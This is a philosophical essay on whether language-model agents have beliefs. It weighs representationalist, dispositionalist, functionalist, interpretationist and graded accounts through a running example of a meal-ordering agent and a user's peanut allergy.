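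The novelist's characters fail this condition. On this view, Microsoft fails it too, and talk of what Microsoft believes is a useful fiction. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and the explanation depends on the lawyer's beliefs about what Microsoft is doing.

Bradley objects that the condition is either false or excludes language agents as well. It seems false because a creator, or the operators of a simulation we live in, might have planned everything we do. Somebody else's thoughts about our behaviour would then explain it, but we would still have beliefs. And the condition might exclude language agents because designers choose the agents' first beliefs and desires, as a novelist does for her characters.

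The second half of this objection is weaker as it stands. Park and colleagues decided that Isabella wanted a party, but they didn't decide what she would say to each guest. The meal agent's developer has probably never thought about Dana's pad thai. The condition concerns thoughts about the behaviour itself, so writing an agent's biography doesn't make someone its puppeteer.

The model is a more plausible puppeteer. If it thinks about what a helpful assistant would do and then writes that, it is in the novelist's position, and the character has no beliefs of its own. Saying that the believer is the whole system, and that the model is only a part of it, doesn't help, because the lawyer is part of Microsoft too. So the condition lets the character or the system have beliefs only if the model has no thoughts about what they are doing. Anyone who thinks the model is a thinker, as an actor is,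 would have to give up either the condition or the claim that the system has beliefs.

Bradley's other point, about the creator, is a good reason to give up the condition, or at least to change it. One could ask whether the outside thoughts produce the behaviour through the thing's own states. A puppeteer raises a puppet's arm by pulling a string, whereas a creator who planned a person's life would have given her beliefs that lead her to act as she does. Ordinary deception also works through the person's own beliefs. If Tom tells a waiter that Dana's allergy is gone so that the waiter will bring her satay, Tom's thoughts about that act help to explain it, but the waiter still believes the lie. The meal agent could likewise believe the false entry that Tom put in its store, if the entry guides its orders as other entries do. If Tom instead logged in to the agent's account and typed the satay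 order himself, the order would not be evidence of what the agent believed.

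## Can the two accounts be combined?

The entry "Dana is allergic to peanuts" usually explains why the meal agent keeps peanuts out of her lunch, warns the restaurant and answers correctly when she asks. So one could propose that stored entries are the usual cause of an agent's dispositions, but that having those dispositions makes the agent a believer.

Dispositionalism allows the two accounts to be combined, because Schwitzgebel's version doesn't require the dispositions to come from any particular architecture. A text file and a search program might produce them as well as a brain does. A dispositionalist can also accept the experiments in which agents stopped using a technique after researchers erased it from their notes, since these show what the dispositions depended on.

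Schwitzgebel has considered a similar compromise for people, in which nobody could have the dispositions without the right representations. He thinks it concedes too much, because the science of memory is too unsettled to support it. If scientists found a single structure that people have whenever they believe their daughter is at school, he would give up dispositionalism. We know far more about how language agents store information, but they don't rely on a single structure either. The meal agent might avoid peanuts for Dana because of an entry in its memory, a line in its standing instructions, or documents about her that a developer used in training.

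A representationalist would object that the compromise makes the entry a cause of the belief rather than the belief itself. If the agent leaves peanuts out of the order because it believes Dana is allergic, a representationalist counts that belief among the causes of the order. On the compromise, the entry causes the order, and the belief is the pattern of behaviour that the order is part of. A representationalist would also deny that an agent could believe something by having the right dispositions without a suitable representation. So the compromise is dispositionalism with an added claim about what usually causes an agent's dispositions.

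### Functionalism

Functionalism looks like a more even compromise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalists hold that what makes something a belief or a pain is its role in the system, not what it is made of. That role includes the state's causes, its interactions with other mental states and the behaviour it produces. Functionalists therefore accept inner states that cause behaviour, as representationalists do, but they also allow that very different systems can share a belief.

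David Lewis's method, which Schwitzgebel borrows to keep his own theory from being circular, defines such states together. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis imagines a detective telling the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. The story describes all three by what they did and how they dealt with one another, without defining any of them first, and whoever fits the whole story is X, Y and Z. Lewis treats words like "belief" and "desire" as if they came from a similar story about how minds work. In such a story about the meal agent, the belief about Dana's allergy is the state that results from messages about the allergy and, together with a desire to keep her safe, leads to an order without peanuts. A full version would need many more details, for example to distinguish this belief from the belief that she hates peanuts.

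Suppose the entry about Dana plays the role of the belief in this account. Functionalists disagree about whether the entry is the belief. Realizer functionalists identify the belief with whatever plays the role, which in this agent is the entry. Role functionalists identify it with the property of having something that plays the role. If a second agent learned about Dana's allergy in training, a role functionalist can say that both agents have the same belief, while a realizer functionalist has to say that their beliefs are different states that play the same role.

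Realizer functionalism keeps the representationalist idea that the belief itself causes the order. Role functionalists have more trouble with this because, if the entry and the model's processing of it fully explain the order, the further property of having something in that role seems to have nothing left to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the causal exclusion problem and notes that some philosophers raise it against dispositions in general. So functionalism doesn't remove the disagreement about whether the entry is the belief or only produces it.

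### Entries that don't play their usual role

Functionalists also have to decide whether a state must play its role in the system that has it, or need only belong to a kind that usually plays that role. A heart that has stopped pumping, for example, is still a heart. Lewis imagined a madman whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he thought this could still be pain. By the same reasoning, a peanut entry that the program never retrieves might still be a belief, because it has the same format as hundreds of entries that do guide the agent.

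Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Mad Belief?*, argues that a state is a belief only if it plays the role of a belief in the person who has it. He asks us to imagine that Daiyu supposedly believes most pearls are white because she watched the sun set over the Pacific for four seconds. She says that most pearls are black, and she wouldn't suggest pearls to a friend looking for white jewellery. Her supposed belief only makes her flush on the left side when she talks on the telephone, and say "seventeen" when someone asks her for a number between one and twenty. Schwitzgebel concludes that she doesn't believe most pearls are white. The state's strange origin doesn't rule it out, since on his view a belief can arise in any way. The unretrieved entry has a normal origin but no effects, so on this view it isn't a belief either.

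Someone who relies on what is usual also has to choose a comparison group. Suppose the entry is on line 240 of an index, and only the first 200 lines load. The entry is a belief if we compare it with the whole index, since most entries guide the agent, but not if we compare it only with entries after line 200, since none of those do. *Of Mice and Madmen* argues that Lewis's reliance on what is normal in a population leads to a much larger problem, since it would let us attribute any internally consistent set of beliefs and desires to anyone.

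Functionalists can more easily accommodate a disposition that doesn't come from a stored entry. When the agent avoids satay because of what it learned in training, something in the model may play the role of the belief that satay contains peanuts. A role functionalist can attribute the belief without knowing what that something is, while a realizer functionalist would still want to identify it.

### Interpretationism

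Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett base their accounts of belief on how we interpret behaviour. According to their view, interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by those states. We don't have to find a separate inner item for each belief. Unlike Schwitzgebel's theory, interpretationism doesn't count private experience as part of believing something.

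Dennett held that beliefs and desires pick out real patterns in behaviour, which someone who described only the physical parts would miss. He therefore denied that beliefs are only useful fictions. Fodor, by contrast, thought that explanations in terms of belief and desire work so well because beliefs and desires are real structures inside the head.

An interpretationist has no reason to mention an entry that the search always misses, because it doesn't help explain anything the agent does. But an entry that is unused only because nobody has ordered for Dana affects what we should expect the agent to do when someone does. And if the agent avoids satay and can say why, an interpretationist will say that it believes satay contains peanuts, wherever that information is.

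The memory store can still matter indirectly to an interpretationist. Goldstein and Levinstein object that current agents start each session from a blank slate, so they don't build up a lasting set of beliefs. A memory store weakens that objection, but only if the agent uses it regularly. If the agent learns about Dana's allergy in March and takes it into account in June, its behaviour fits a pattern that extends over several months.

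### How much coherence does an agent need?

Interpretationists can't attribute beliefs and desires to a system unless its behaviour is fairly coherent. Realists about representation, who hold that representations are real internal states, can identify those states first and then ask whether they fit together. If an agent's memory store contains both "Dana is allergic to peanuts" and "Dana has no food allergies", a realist can count both as representations even if the agent orders food for her at random.

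Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), argues that realists should add a requirement of coherence to their accounts of what makes an AI system an agent. Someone who wants both food and the good opinion of their friends may hold back at a buffet. If the weight they gave each goal kept changing, they would keep undoing what they had just achieved. The meal agent would do the same if it paid extra for a peanut-free kitchen on Monday and then ordered Dana peanut satay on Tuesday to save the same amount.

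Shea thinks coherence comes in degrees and matters more as agents become more sophisticated, because they have more ways to work against themselves. He therefore wants engineers to build or train agents to keep their representations consistent and their purposes unified. For the meal agent, engineers could add a process that resolves contradictory entries and a fixed rule that safety comes before price.

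Although Shea's argument is about agency, it affects the compromise. Suppose a representationalist accepts that entries are beliefs only in a system coherent enough to be an agent. Then whether Dana's entry is a belief depends partly on what the agent does with its other entries and goals. The theory is then closer to dispositionalism, though it still requires a representation.

### Belief as a matter of degree

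In *Mad Belief?*, Schwitzgebel also uses Daiyu to argue that belief comes in degrees. We could imagine a long series of people between her and someone who plainly believes that most pearls are white, each slightly more normal than the last, with no obvious point at which belief begins. We could make a similar series for the peanut entry by gradually improving the search, from one that never finds the entry to one that always does.

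In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (*Frontiers in Psychology*), Shevlin (2026) uses the idea of degrees to defend the view that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps few other mental states. The paper distinguishes deep mental concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from shallow ones, which mostly don't. Mental imagery is fairly deep. Some people report having no mental images but still do well at tasks such as rotating objects in the mind, and we say that they manage without imagery, not that they have another kind of it. Belief seems shallower, since we often attribute it based on how someone behaves over a long period, as when a friend avoids meat and campaigns against farming animals.

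Representationalists such as Fodor, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think a belief is an underlying state, not just a set of dispositions. Shevlin replies that their account may be right for human belief but too narrow for belief in general. For comparison, vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, detect light with different types of cell, which respond to it in opposite ways. A theory of animal vision therefore has to be more abstract than a theory of vertebrate vision, which should mention the vertebrate type of cell. Perhaps there is likewise a broader scientific category that includes both human beliefs and the corresponding states of language models, though Shevlin doesn't claim that anyone has found it.

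The category shouldn't be so broad that it includes every chess program that seems to "want" to protect its queen. Shevlin points out that a chess program's belief-like states concern only the game, while a language model's cover almost every subject people write about, and the model can combine them to reach new conclusions. To describe the remaining differences, Shevlin suggests comparing states along several dimensions, such as how they respond to evidence, how freely they combine in inference and how much emotion comes with them.

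On this approach, the unretrieved peanut entry can rank low in one respect and higher in another. It plays no part in inference, but the program may still correct it when Dana sends new information, so in a way it responds to evidence. What the model learned about satay in training is almost the opposite. It combines easily with facts about Dana, but a message from a restaurant doesn't change the model's weights.

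That could matter a great deal if, as Grace Helton argues, we have a belief only when we can change it in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adapt to new information within a context. If a restaurant writes that its satay sauce contains only cashews, the agent can take this into account while the message is in its context, but it will later assume peanuts again unless the program saves the correction.

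A graded account describes such cases better than a plain yes or no, but it doesn't include a rule for weighing the dimensions. Two people could agree completely about how the agent uses an entry and still disagree about whether it believes what the entry expresses.

### Setting the question aside

Chalmers avoids this disagreement by attributing quasi-beliefs to language models, which requires only that we can interpret their behaviour as a believer's. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that an interpretationist would define belief itself this way. But Chalmers is only stipulating what a new word means, so a representationalist can agree that the meal agent quasi-believes Dana is allergic without agreeing that it believes anything. Like Schwitzgebel's belief*, quasi-belief sets aside consciousness, but it also sets aside the dispute about representations.

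The term "quasi-belief" lets people discuss what an agent will do without first settling what belief is. For example, an engineer might ask whether the agent quasi-believes that it is ordering from Lotus or from another restaurant, since this affects which menu it will use. Calling a state a quasi-belief leaves open whether it is also a real belief, so anyone who claims that agents have only quasi-beliefs needs a separate argument.

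Quasi-beliefs are also easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to where its charger used to be can quasi-believe that the charger is still there. The term "quasi-belief" might also suggest that an agent is roughly like a person in general, when it resembles one in some situations and not at all in others. Chalmers answers that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for many quasi-beliefs, and that a model lacks them in areas where its behaviour is too inconsistent.

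The term "quasi-belief" changes little for the compromise. A stored entry that the agent's search always misses gives the agent no quasi-belief, and a disposition can be enough for one even without a stored entry. But both results follow from how Chalmers defined the term, so they give a representationalist no reason to accept the same answers about belief.

### Which notion is useful for what?

To predict what the agent will order, we need to know its dispositions. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside a model is not enough. One of their reasons is that a person can accept a claim as good enough to act on without believing it. Suppose the agent has only Tom's word that Dana is allergic to peanuts. It might leave them out because a mistake could hurt her, but write "unconfirmed" on a form for her doctor.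 Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief is supposed to be more stable and to respond to evidence. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes could tell the two apart, since both influence what a model does. To distinguish them, we would have to change the stakes and the evidence separately and see how the agent responds.

Looking for representations helps more than describing dispositions when a developer wants to find the cause of a mistake. Suppose two agents both order satay for Dana and tell her that they know of no allergies. One never saved her allergy, and the other saved it in a part of its index that never loads. The two may behave identically in every ordinary situation, so the developer couldn't learn what to fix from a description of their dispositions. The first agent needs to ask Dana about her diet, and the second needs a better way to load its notes. The developer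 can find this out without deciding whether the second agent "believed" that she was allergic.

Choosing a notion for judging the agent's conduct is harder. Suppose Dana gets ill, and her employer asks whether the second agent knew about her allergy. If storage is enough for knowledge, it knew. That seems unfair if the question is whether it ignored a known danger, since the entry never reached the model. But if only dispositions count, a company could reduce what its agent "knew" by giving it a worse search, and the company shouldn't escape blame that way. We can say the agent didn't know and still hold the company responsible for collecting the information and failing to make it available.

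The answer may also depend on the accusation. To accuse an agent of deceit, we need more than a true entry somewhere in its files. If the agent told Dana that her lunch contained no peanuts, we would have to know whether it was disposed to treat the dish as containing them, for example by warning other people about it. To accuse it of carelessness, we might need to show only that it could easily have checked its notes. Shevlin notes that legal and practical institutions often set their own working standards for such concepts without waiting for philosophers to agree. Shevlin thinks labels such as "deceit" are appropriate for agents when they track behaviour that is stable across contexts, not a single odd reply.

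### When the causes and the dispositions separate

The compromise describes what entries usually do, so it needs a further rule for the exceptions. If the rule requires both an entry and the right dispositions, an agent that learned about Dana's allergy in training doesn't believe she is allergic, even if it never makes a mistake about her food. The rule could be that either one is enough, but then every unread entry is a belief again. If only the dispositions count, the compromise gives the same answers as dispositionalism.

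Suppose Dana tells the agent about her peanut allergy in March, and the program saves this on line 240 of the memory file. The agent loads only the first 200 lines, so it keeps ordering her dishes with peanuts all spring. In June, a developer raises the limit to 300 lines, and the agent starts ordering her safe food. If what the agent believes depends on its dispositions, it came to believe that she is allergic in June, although nobody told it anything new. Someone who thinks it already believed this in March is counting the stored sentence as a belief, and has to explain why that belief didn't affect the agent's orders for three months.

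Ordinary usage may not settle which answer is right. According to Schwitzgebel, Krzysztof Posłajko thinks our everyday concept of belief involves stored inner states that cause behaviour, which would favour the March date. Schwitzgebel thinks the everyday concept has conflicting elements, so we can make it precise in more than one way and should choose on practical grounds. An office manager who wants to know when the agent became safe to use for Dana's orders needs the June date. A developer who wants to know how long the problem went unnoticed also needs the March date.
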